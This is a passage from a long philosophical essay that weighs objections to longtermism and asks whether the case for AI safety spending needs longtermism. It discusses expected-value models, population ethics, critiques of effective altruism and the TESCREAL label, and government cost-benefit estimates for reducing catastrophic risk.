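One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, considers a rule that lets you choose any option unless another is better on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. Suppose $100 for AI safety saves 100 lives on one assignment and 0.001 on another, while $100 for bednets saves 0.025 on both. Neither option is better on both assignments, so the rule allows either. Mogensen argues that this rule is plausible and that, given deep uncertainty about indirect effects, it undermines many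 effective altruists' rankings of causes.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable assignment gives the low figure of 0.001 lives per $100, though they admit that this is contentious. To reach it, one must expect only 10¹⁴ future people, put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.001 percent and assume that $1 billion would remove only 0.001 percent of that risk. Thorstad's model can also favor bednets under more moderate assumptions. At a constant 20 percent risk, Greaves and MacAskill's own AI assumptions give 0.05 lives per $100, so bednets save more lives for the same money if $1 billion prevents less than 0.5 percent of AI catastrophes instead of the 1 percent they assume. Their claim that the lower assignments are unreasonable therefore depends heavily on whether one can reasonably be confident that risk will stay high.

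Another reason for doubt is that people today may be overlooking something as important as science. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without imagining the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people have to act on the evidence they have, and that a calculation can include a category for possibilities nobody has thought of. But nobody knows what value to give that category, so including it doesn't make the result more reliable.

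Their better answer is that if nobody yet knows how to improve the far future, society could wait, and meanwhile pay for research or invest money for later generations to spend. Premise 4 then holds unless no useful action exists now and research is almost certain never to find one. However, this answer supports studying the future more strongly than it supports any particular project.

Tarsney, in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, asks how quickly the benefits of an action fade. In the version that Thorstad describes, one million dollars can either provide 10,000 years of healthy life now or slightly raise the chance, by *p*, that humanity survives the next thousand years. The survivors then settle the stars in every direction at speed *s*. Each year there is a probability *r* that some later event destroys humanity anyway and wipes out the gain. The expected gain is

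*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ*n*(*st*)) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *v*ₑ is the value of life on Earth, *v*ₛ the value of life around each settled star, *n*(*st*) the number of stars within reach after *t* years, and e^(−*rt*) the chance that the gain lasts that long. The number of stars grows with the cube of time, but the exponential term eventually shrinks faster.

Tarsney finds that the long-term option is better if the annual risk is below 0.000135, or about 1.3 percent per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would stay on each new planet for about a thousand years before moving on, which makes expansion twenty times slower. The long-term option is then better only if the risk is below about 0.15 percent per century, and at Tarsney's original threshold the near-term option is 500 times better.

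Within the galaxy, the value from the stars is roughly proportional to *s*³/*r*⁴, so it is extremely sensitive to the annual risk, *r*. A 1 percent chance that this risk is ten times lower multiplies the expected value by about 100. Tarsney's model makes the uncertainty explicit, but the answer still depends on how safe the distant future might be.

### Whether unborn people can lose out

Premise 2 combines a claim about time with a claim about population. The claim about time is easier to defend. If welfare counted 1 percent less for each year of delay, one death today would matter as much as about 23,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38 percent agreed that the discount rate on welfare should be zero. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails with even a modest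 positive rate.

According to the claim about population, a future is worse if happy people who could have existed never do. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the trillions who never came to exist would not suffer a loss. If this view is right, most of the value in Bostrom's calculation disappears.

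This view is attractive because people don't usually mourn children nobody conceived, but it is difficult to make consistent. Suppose that a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better life. If adding a happy child is exactly neutral, having no child is as good as each of the other two options, so those two must be equally good. Yet the child is clearly better off in one of them. A defender can say that having a child and having none are incomparable instead of equally good. But most large policies change how many people will be born, so many policies would be incomparable too.

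Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to create a child who is certain to suffer terribly. If that child's misery is a reason not to create it, one would expect another child's happiness to be a reason to create that one. Anyone who denies this also has to explain the asymmetry.

Climate policy raises a third problem. Cutting emissions changes people's lives enough that different individuals will be born a century from now. Those who live in a hotter world would not have existed if emissions had been cut, so the emissions have not made them worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, it is therefore hard to explain why governments should protect them. Wider versions of the view solve this by comparing how well people fare in each future, even when they are different people.

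Judging outcomes by total welfare also has a notorious implication: ten billion people with excellent lives, at 100 units of welfare each, are a worse outcome than 1.1 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at one unit each. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. One can reject it and still consider extinction a loss, because one can value additional happy lives without ranking outcomes by total welfare. But philosophers have not found a theory of population that avoids all the unwelcome results.

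Greaves and MacAskill try to avoid the dispute. A superintelligent ruler might control a huge population for millions of years, and preventing a cruel ruler would improve lives that will exist either way. Wide person-affecting views can count that as a benefit. Their argument also applies if the future would be worse than nothing on average, as some pessimists believe. In their chapter of the 2025 volume, Heather Browning and Walter Veit point out that nonhuman animals vastly outnumber people and that many suffer, so a larger future is not automatically better.

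This reply leaves longtermism much more dependent on AI, since preventing asteroid strikes and pandemics mostly affects whether people exist. It also raises unresolved questions about consciousness, because the population under such a ruler might be almost entirely machines.

### Adding up small benefits

The argument so far is about which outcomes are better. To show what people ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill add the principle that when the stakes are very high, and the best options require neither serious wrongdoing nor great sacrifice, one ought to choose an option close to the best. They think this applies to most people in rich countries who are deciding where to donate. The principle does not justify atrocities for the sake of the future, because it excludes serious wrongdoing.

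Some moral views reject the way this argument adds up benefits. Many people think that preventing mild headaches, however many, could not justify letting someone die. Similarly, a donation that reduces existential risk improves each future person's prospects only minutely, while bednets may save a particular child's life. The working paper *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* concludes that this conflict is too deep for longtermists to resolve by adjusting their own view, so they would do better to argue against anti-aggregative views.

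Greaves and MacAskill respond that these limits would excuse people from too many duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any other individual, but many people think he had a duty to fight. Voting and cutting one's carbon emissions raise the same issue. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, so the examples may not settle what a donor owes to particular patients whom the same money could save.

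## Objections to longtermism from justice and history

Moral philosophers who criticise longtermism mostly question whether the benefits to the far future are as large as expected-value calculations suggest. Other critics would object even if those calculations were right. They doubt that people who are poor today should go without help for the sake of those benefits, or that a few philosophers and donors should make that choice for everyone.

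### Who gains and who pays

Adding up welfare counts a benefit the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but this hardly changes longtermist calculations. If 10¹⁸ people are still to come, Greaves and MacAskill's estimates make $100 for AI safety 40 million times as valuable as $100 for malaria bednets. A prioritarian who still preferred bednets would have to give one poor child's life more weight than 40 million others. Ordinary concern for the poor could justify choosing bednets only if the ratio were close to David Thorstad's figure of two, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and always faces a high risk of extinction.

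Contractualists avoid the problem by not adding up different people's claims. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if one cannot justify it to the people it affects, which usually means comparing their claims one at a time. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, argues that this theory generally favours helping very poor people alive today over protecting future people, even when the latter has higher expected value.

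If $1 billion of bednets protects 100 million children and saves 250,000 of them, each child's risk of dying falls by 0.25 percentage points. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, the same money spent on AI safety lowers each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.001 points. Each child's claim to the money is therefore 250 times as strong as that of a person protected by AI safety, and counting trillions of unborn people doesn't strengthen any individual's claim. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the child's claim is only 2.5 times as strong. But comparing only individual claims makes it hard to explain why a rescuer should save a large group instead of one person who stands to lose slightly more.

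Longtermists reply that future people are powerless too, since they cannot vote, protest or lobby. MacAskill presents longtermism as an extension of the ideals behind civil rights and women's suffrage. The philosopher Alice Crary finds this comparison farcical. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argues that environmental and anti-racist movements were fighting for a livable future long before longtermists claimed the idea.

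Crary's main example of who is harmed comes from climate change. MacAskill and Toby Ord both ask whether warming could end humanity, and both rank it below AI and engineered pathogens. Ord writes that 13 degrees of warming would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary objects that this way of ranking dangers makes deaths that are already happening seem less important, and that most of the people dying are racialised and Indigenous people, whom past injustice left exposed. MacAskill calls the possible damage to poor tropical countries a "colossal injustice", but she complains that he then drops the subject. Someone can rank a danger low as an extinction risk without ignoring the people it kills, but the ranking does matter when a donor uses it to divide a budget.

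### A passage about rich and poor countries

Critics often illustrate the distributive objection with a page from Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) argued that what matters most is the general path our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years. Beckstead later directed grants at Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, so his views on where money does the most good mattered in practice.

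Beckstead's thesis separates an action's predictable short-term benefits from its "ripple effects". Curing a blind child improves the child's life, but it also makes them a more productive adult and frees their parents' time, which affects other people. If such effects last long enough, they could exceed the original benefit. Beckstead drew two conclusions that he called surprising. First, reducing suffering on factory farms now seemed less important to him, because it does little to shape the far future. Second, saving lives in poor countries may have smaller ripple effects, because richer countries have "substantially more innovation" and more productive workers. He wrote that lives in both places matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards, but he now found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country,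 other things being equal.

Beckstead qualifies this sentence in his thesis. He uses "important" only for good and bad consequences for the world as a whole, and he sets aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. He writes that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions extend, or even whether they are good. He is also not very confident in his main claim. According to Crary, he later added a note to the page denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. She replies that he has not disavowed the reasoning.

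Effective altruists who defend the passage point out that other things are far from equal, because saving a life costs so much more in a rich country. MacAskill's rule of thumb is that a pound does a hundred times more good in a poor country. On that figure, a donor should prefer the rich country only if saving a life there did over a hundred times as much good, including ripple effects. The passage therefore does not support the claim that longtermists want to move aid from the poor to the rich.

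Its reasoning is weak even on longtermist terms. More innovation mostly brings progress forward, which Ord considers far less valuable than preventing extinction, and it can also bring forward dangerous technology. The country that innovates most today may not do so for long. In the twelfth century, there was far more science in Baghdad than in London. The argument from ripple effects also requires the more ambitious form of longtermism that Greaves and Tarsney call expansive, in which far-future effects decide nearly every choice. Someone who thinks that only a few special projects can shape the far future has no reason to rank ordinary lives this way.

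The remaining objection is serious because Beckstead's argument treats a country's wealth as evidence of how much good it does to save someone there, and part of that wealth comes from conquest and slavery. A method that sets justice aside therefore counts the results of past wrongs as a reason to favour those who gained from them. Beckstead narrows his claim by excluding justice, but anyone who wants to act on the claim has to consider justice as well.

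### A small field choosing for humanity

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the case about legitimacy from inside the field, when Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they call the study of global catastrophes vital but object to the approach that has dominated it, which they name the "techno-utopian approach". It combines strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the sum of welfare, and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to become something better than human.

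Cremer and Kemp find these values in the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", a state in which civilisation has about as much control over nature as physics allows. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would not think these two futures equally bad.

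A longtermist can answer that two outcomes may belong to one category without being equally bad. However, Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, under which people should maximise the chance of avoiding any existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule has no reason to prefer the peaceful billion years to the war. The criticism therefore applies to the rule, even if it overstates what the definition implies.

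Some evidence suggests that these values are unusual. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp concede that unpopularity does not make a view false. Surveys of the public are also mixed, since support for adding future people depends on context and judgements about extinction change with the wording.

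Climate scientists don't resemble the general population either, and few people think this disqualifies them. Cremer and Kemp's 2024 version addresses this by arguing that existential risk scholars influence politics as well as doing research. They advise governments, a report by the UN secretary-general adopted some of their language, and Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was Britain's prime minister. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, with money from billionaires. Cremer and Kemp consider it "highly risky" to give such a group privileged influence over the fate of humanity.

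They propose four changes:

- separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society;
- state the moral and factual assumptions behind each risk analysis;
- use methods from disaster research and climate science, and bring in people with different values;
- submit policy recommendations to democratic judgement, through public deliberation as well as surveys.

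The first proposal makes the last one more workable. Although a panel of randomly chosen citizens is not equipped to estimate how likely an AI system is to escape control, it can decide how much danger a country should accept in exchange for faster progress, provided that experts have not already hidden an answer to that question in their definitions.

Some longtermists reply that a vote among the living is undemocratic because it excludes future people, who make up almost everyone with something at stake. This is a reason for today's voters to consider later generations, perhaps through an official who represents them, but it doesn't give authority to any group that claims to know what those generations would want, since nobody can ask them.

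Publishing the criticism was difficult. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, including over whether donors would stop funding them or their institutions. One person who recommends grants responded that well-argued criticism of orthodoxy counts strongly in an applicant's favour, and that the paper had changed some of his assumptions about technology. Both accounts can be honest, but a junior researcher still has to decide whether to publish before learning how the funder will react.

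### Taking institutions as given

In 2015, the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a different political complaint in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. Effective altruists ask what difference one more doctor, donation or career would make, given what everyone else is going to do. Srinivasan argues that in asking this they treat the rest of the world as fixed. For example, MacAskill helped a student decide whether to enter politics. He put her chance of becoming a member of parliament at one in thirty, estimated the resources a typical member controls, and valued the attempt at £8 million. No comparable figure exists for joining a movement that wants to reorganise the economy, because its success depends on many people acting together and would produce a society too different from the current one to put a price on.

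Srinivasan grants that effective altruists could in principle support a revolution, or include justice and dignity in their calculations. She objects that their method adds less to common sense as the figures become less certain, and that a movement that never asks why people are poor will mostly suit those who like things as they are.

Crary's *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) discusses Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave nine animal charities one of its top two ratings in 2019. Of the eight that focused on farmed animals, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two sought to change the food system. The group explained that it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term welfare gains. Critics call this measurability bias, the habit of favouring work whose results are easy to count.

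Defenders answer that better measurement, informed by history and political theory, would fix the problem. Crary thinks it would not. She draws on Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and other philosophers at Oxford in the mid-twentieth century to argue that recognising an injustice takes moral sensitivity and knowledge of particular circumstances. People who try to judge without a particular standpoint, she argues, will miss what matters. She considers the calculations about trillions of future people empty because they assume that one can rank whole worlds from outside.

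Her argument is so broad that it would also count against a health ministry that compares a vaccine with a dialysis unit by the years of healthy life each one provides, and a ministry with a limited budget has to compare them somehow. In *Social Beneficence*, Barrett takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that political philosophers are preoccupied with justice and should pay much more attention to how much good institutions do. If he is right, judging institutions by their consequences is a neglected part of politics. But his defence of this approach in principle doesn't show that longtermists have used it well.

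The older charge of measurability bias does not apply directly to longtermism, which favours some of the least measurable work being funded. Beckstead lists better political systems and the spread of humanitarian values among ways to shape the far future, and safety groups now campaign for laws that AI companies oppose. Crary adapts the charge, arguing that longtermists consider only remedies that leave the economic system in place. She dismisses as empty MacAskill's remark that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, because he then recommends donating to effective charities. Her criticism fairly describes his advice to individual readers, but it is a weaker objection to the theory, which would favour deeper economic change if someone showed that such change made a good future much more likely.

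### What a vast future might excuse

Émile Torres's 2021 essay *Against longtermism*, in the magazine Aeon, argues that longtermism is dangerous because nearly any harm looks small beside the loss of trillions of lives. Torres borrows an example from Olle Häggström, who himself sides with AI safety advocates. It imagines a lunatic who has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity and is hiding somewhere in Germany. A president who counts 10¹⁶ future lives, as Bostrom does, would calculate that killing everyone in Germany saves ten billion lives on average.

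Longtermists can point out that the president has miscalculated, because a nuclear attack on Germany would raise the risk of a world war by far more than one in a million. This answers the example but still lets a calculation decide whether to attack. Their main answer is that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. Greaves and MacAskill do not assume consequentialism, and their principle of duty excludes serious wrongdoing.

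This works if the prohibition is absolute. Many philosophers who accept moral constraints think it is permissible to break them when the stakes pass some threshold, so that one may kill an innocent person to save a million. If 10¹⁶ future lives count towards the threshold, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could exceed it. A longtermist who wants to keep the constraint has to say that possible future lives don't count towards the threshold in the same way as present lives, which gives up some of the impartiality that led to longtermism.

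The other safeguard is to hedge between moral theories, the subject of MacAskill's doctoral thesis. The simplest method multiplies each theory's verdict by one's confidence in it. Suppose the president has 90 percent confidence in a theory that counts each killing as a thousand deaths and ignores the unborn, and 10 percent in total utilitarianism. After this weighting, killing 80 million Germans counts as 72 billion deaths under the first theory, while the benefit under utilitarianism is about one billion lives, so the attack is wrong. But if the future contains 10²⁴ people, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the weighted benefit rises to 10¹⁷ lives, more than a million times the harm. Hedging therefore protects people only if the method prevents the theory with the largest numbers from determining the result, for instance by giving each theory a limited number of votes.

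Beckstead had no solution to the paradoxes of tiny probabilities either, and advised people to keep using inconsistent principles "tastefully". That is reasonable advice in a seminar, but it would not restrain a president who made decisions by calculating expected value.

There is some evidence of how these safeguards work in practice. According to Srinivasan, MacAskill once argued that the harm done by a charitable banker was morally irrelevant, because someone else would have taken the job and done the same harm. He later found the comparison harder to make than he had thought and stopped recommending the parts of banking that he believed cause direct harm. In 2012, MacAskill advised Sam Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away. Bankman-Fried later ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. People dispute whether he cheated customers for the sake of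 the future or for ordinary reasons, and Crary calls the fraud a sideshow. MacAskill's revision shows that longtermists can correct an argument that excuses harm, though this took some years.

### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Gebru and Torres extended their criticism from longtermism to the whole culture around advanced AI. On DAIR's project page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, became a dominant goal in the field. In their paper, which the journal First Monday published in April 2024, they trace much of the motive to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that eugenicists' attitudes to race, class and disability survive in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the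 language of safety to evade accountability.

The letters stand for:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s;
- singularitarianism, which expects machines to improve themselves until change becomes too fast to predict;
- cosmism, in its modern form a hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space;
- rationalism, a community that tries to reason better and grew up around the website LessWrong;
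- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

There is good evidence that the movements' leaders belonged to more than one of them. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and then the Future of Humanity Institute, where much of longtermism took shape. Yudkowsky was a singularitarian before he founded LessWrong. Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* also describes the first of three waves of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist.

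Such links are weaker evidence about everyone else. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* traces effective altruism to the charity evaluators of the 2000s, which first focused on people already alive. Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement, thinks longtermists put too much emphasis on extinction, and he would rather help people escape poverty. Putting him and Bostrom under one label hides one of their main disagreements.

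In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The most obvious problem is that it groups people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, while others with similar hopes for the future want it built as soon as possible. A legislator therefore can't tell from the label whether someone would support a ban.

Torres answers that the two sides disagree within a shared worldview. Both imagine that AGI will bring either utopia or annihilation, but they differ on which is more likely and how fast to proceed. The paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. In its restatement of the paper, Globaia adds that not everyone connected with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know of the connection.

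This is plausible as history. The founders of DeepMind, one of the first companies to pursue AGI, met an early investor through a conference on the singularity. It is less convincing as an explanation of the race today, when companies and governments have hundreds of billions of dollars and military advantage to compete for, and an investor can fund AGI without any interest in space settlement.

### What descent from eugenics can show

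Eugenics is linked to longtermism mainly through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, a biologist who became president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957. Later traces of eugenics include Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less talented people would have more children, although he expected other developments to overtake the problem. In January 2023 he apologised for an explicitly anti-Black email he had written in the mid-1990s, and Crary considers the apology racist as well.

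None of this refutes longtermism, because a method or an argument can be sound whatever its inventor believed. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which researchers use to detect discrimination. The proposals also differ in that eugenicists persuaded governments to sterilise people by force, whereas transhumanists generally want individuals to choose their own enhancements. Critics reply that free choice in an unequal society could still produce a ranking of better and worse kinds of people.

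A group's origins can help explain what it fails to notice. People who have long assumed that humanity ought to surpass itself may write that assumption into a definition without seeing it as a choice, which is what Cremer and Kemp found in "technological maturity". One can check for this by removing the inherited premise and seeing what remains of the argument. Without digital minds or space settlement, Greaves and MacAskill's case shrinks enormously, though on their figures AI safety still does better than bednets. The origins of longtermism are therefore relevant to the largest numbers in the argument and to what counts as a catastrophe, but have little bearing on whether future people matter.

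Effective altruism developed from Peter Singer's work and utilitarianism, so the claim that the bundle's ideologies share a descent from eugenics fits it poorly. The members and donors it shares with the rest of the bundle better explain its place there.

### Testing a system with no defined purpose

Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of attempting a system that is supposed to know everything. This recommendation does not depend on any of this history. An engineer who tests a bridge knows what load it must carry and in what weather, but if a system is meant to do anything anywhere, nobody can say which conditions to test or what counts as a failure.

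If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, but only if the tests are a random sample of the ways people will use it. A hospital can collect such a sample for software that reads one kind of X-ray. But when testing begins on a system that writes programs, gives medical advice and runs errands online, its uses are unknown, and they change once people discover what it can do. *Gender Shades* could measure bias in face analysis because the programs had one task and every answer was right or wrong.

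The claim is too strong if it means that no test of a general system is useful. Evaluators can test for specific abilities, such as whether a model can help a novice make a particular pathogen. If it can, that is a good reason to withhold the model. Failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence of safety, because another prompt or tool might bring it out. Companies can also restrict how they use a general model and test it only for that use, as a bank might with a customer-service assistant. That doesn't help if the model is dangerous during training, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

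A system can also be harmful despite having a defined purpose, as Lavender was. Testing can show whether such a system does its task accurately, but people still have to decide whether anyone should do that task.

Many safety researchers accept the central point. They have listed reliability outside training conditions as a problem since 2016. If companies followed Gebru and Torres's advice to keep to defined tasks, they would have to abandon the projects that Yudkowsky wants governments to ban.

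## Whether the case for AI safety needs longtermism

If the objections to longtermism succeed, they remove one argument for AI safety, but there may be others. AI safety depends on longtermism logically if the case for the work requires longtermism to be true, and historically if longtermists founded, funded and staffed the field.

Historically, AI safety has depended heavily on longtermists and effective altruists. Without them, the field would probably have started later and stayed smaller, although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to similar worries after careers in machine learning. This history doesn't settle whether the case for AI safety logically requires longtermism. A field's work can be sound and useful to people who reject its founders' beliefs, though those beliefs may still influence which problems it works on.

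### Counting only the living

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If only they count, a project that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.2 million lives on average. The cut of 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's calculation saves 82 lives, rather than the 100 million he gets by counting future people.

A 10⁻⁸ cut in the risk would save 82 people in expectation, which bednets could do for $328,000 at $4,000 per life. A cut of 10⁻³ would save 8.2 million. Saving that many with bednets would cost about $33 billion, if they all needed nets. A large cut can therefore justify billions of dollars without any appeal to future generations, whereas spending $1 billion on a 10⁻⁸ cut makes sense only if future generations count for a great deal. But the cost per life saved matters more than the size of the cut. A $10,000 donation that achieved a 10⁻⁸ cut would save lives at $122 each.

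The same method can be applied to Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, which are that an AI catastrophe has a 0.1 percent chance of happening this century and that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. Counting only people alive today, that money would save 82,000 lives at about $12,000 each, three times what it costs to save a life with bednets. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the cost per life falls to $122. AI safety saves lives more cheaply than bednets once the chance exceeds about 0.3 percent, provided that Greaves and MacAskill are right about what $1 billion can achieve.

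The case for AI safety can do without longtermism only if the danger is also near. A catastrophe in 2100 would mostly kill people who are not yet born, so counting today's whole population would exaggerate what the living gain by preventing it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent concerns the next decade, which most people alive now would survive without a catastrophe. Work on large, near risks can therefore be justified without longtermism, but spending heavily on very small reductions in risk cannot.

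### What a government would pay

Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, apply this reasoning to public spending in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024). They ask whether a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would pass the test that American agencies use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war), they put an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe at about 1 percent over the next decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

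Their calculation has four steps:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's fewer than nine billion people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
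3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The money goes out now and the benefit comes later, so they discount it by 7 percent a year for ten years. That leaves $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that estimate and less cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

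The figure of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the package has little to do with AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in spending they itemise, at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance and about $300 billion to biosecurity. They argue that the biosecurity measures would be worthwhile just for preventing pandemics as bad as COVID-19, so the package might pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing. On their values, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

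In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of economic output per head. His main example allows for spending that works badly. It assumes a 1 percent risk, of which spending could remove at most half, and an entire year's output would remove a quarter. Even with no weight on future generations, the best policy in this example is to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for a decade.

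Other assumptions give very different answers. When Jones ran the model 10 million times, the ideal share averaged slightly more than 8 percent. In about a third of the runs it was zero, according to Stanford GSB (2026), because the risk was negligible or the spending did too little to reduce it. His model shows that a large budget can be justified without longtermism, but it can't show that the spending would make AI much safer.

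A government's test is also much easier to pass than a charitable donor's. Reducing the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected five million lives worldwide if the catastrophe would kill five billion people, so Shulman and Thornley's package costs up to $80,000 per life saved. With the 0.5-point reduction they prefer, it costs $16,000, which is four times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The package is a good purchase for a government that protects its own citizens, but on these figures a donor who values all living people equally and ignores future generations should buy bednets first.

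### How often the two views differ

The writer Scott Alexander thinks the philosophical argument rarely matters in practice. His *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) cites a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. He wrote that anyone under about 50 might die from unaligned AI along with everyone they know, and that telling people this persuades them better than asking them to care about the year 30,000. He allowed some exceptions, such as a longtermist paying for a tiny increase in economic growth that compounds over centuries, or for slow improvements in people's values.

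Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good charities could save for $30 million. He doubted that anyone was asking for $30 million to achieve so little. The forecaster Eli Lifland was less sure, pointing out in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) that this price is equivalent to $3 billion for reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points. One proposed fund hoped to buy the same reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion. The price Alexander dismissed is only three times the top of that range, which is well within the error of such estimates.

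Lifland roughly estimated that, counting only those now alive, saving one life costs $375 through AI safety, $450 through animal welfare (converted into human lives) and $4,500 through bednets. He thought estimates like these could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so the gap between AI safety and animal welfare is too small to show which costs less. Returns also diminish as spending grows, and one commenter guessed that they might be 10 to 100 times lower after the first billion dollars. That would raise the cost of saving a life through AI safety to between $3,750 and $37,500, which could be more than the cost through bednets.

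Alexander replied that his own view rested on the idea that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. This idea involves some concern for the future, but far less than strong longtermism demands. Many people seem to agree with it when prompted. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of respondents who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23 to 50 percent when researchers asked them to consider long-term consequences.

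Shulman and Thornley identify three things that longtermism would add to government policy:

- refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, which would do little for most people alive today;
- spending on measures too expensive to pass the ordinary test;
- a shift of money from nuclear war towards AI and pandemics, because Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent but the chance that it permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1 percent.

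They expect these additions to reduce existential risk only slightly further, because the ordinary test already justifies funding the best measures and because the measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system had already halved the second chance, the laboratories would reduce it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

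A government that followed strong longtermism might cut pensions and medical care for small gains in safety, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to rule out such policies, in private lobbying as well as in public, and to persuade citizens instead. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for refuges. Shulman and Thornley's approach partly meets Cremer and Kemp's demand for democratic control, but it doesn't bind private donors.

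### How long to wait

Longtermism makes a bigger difference to how fast companies should build advanced AI. William MacAskill replied to Alexander's post that any agreement between the two views was "very fragile". People who cared only about the present generation might want to build AI faster if they decided that aligned AI could make them almost immortal and that the danger was small by comparison.

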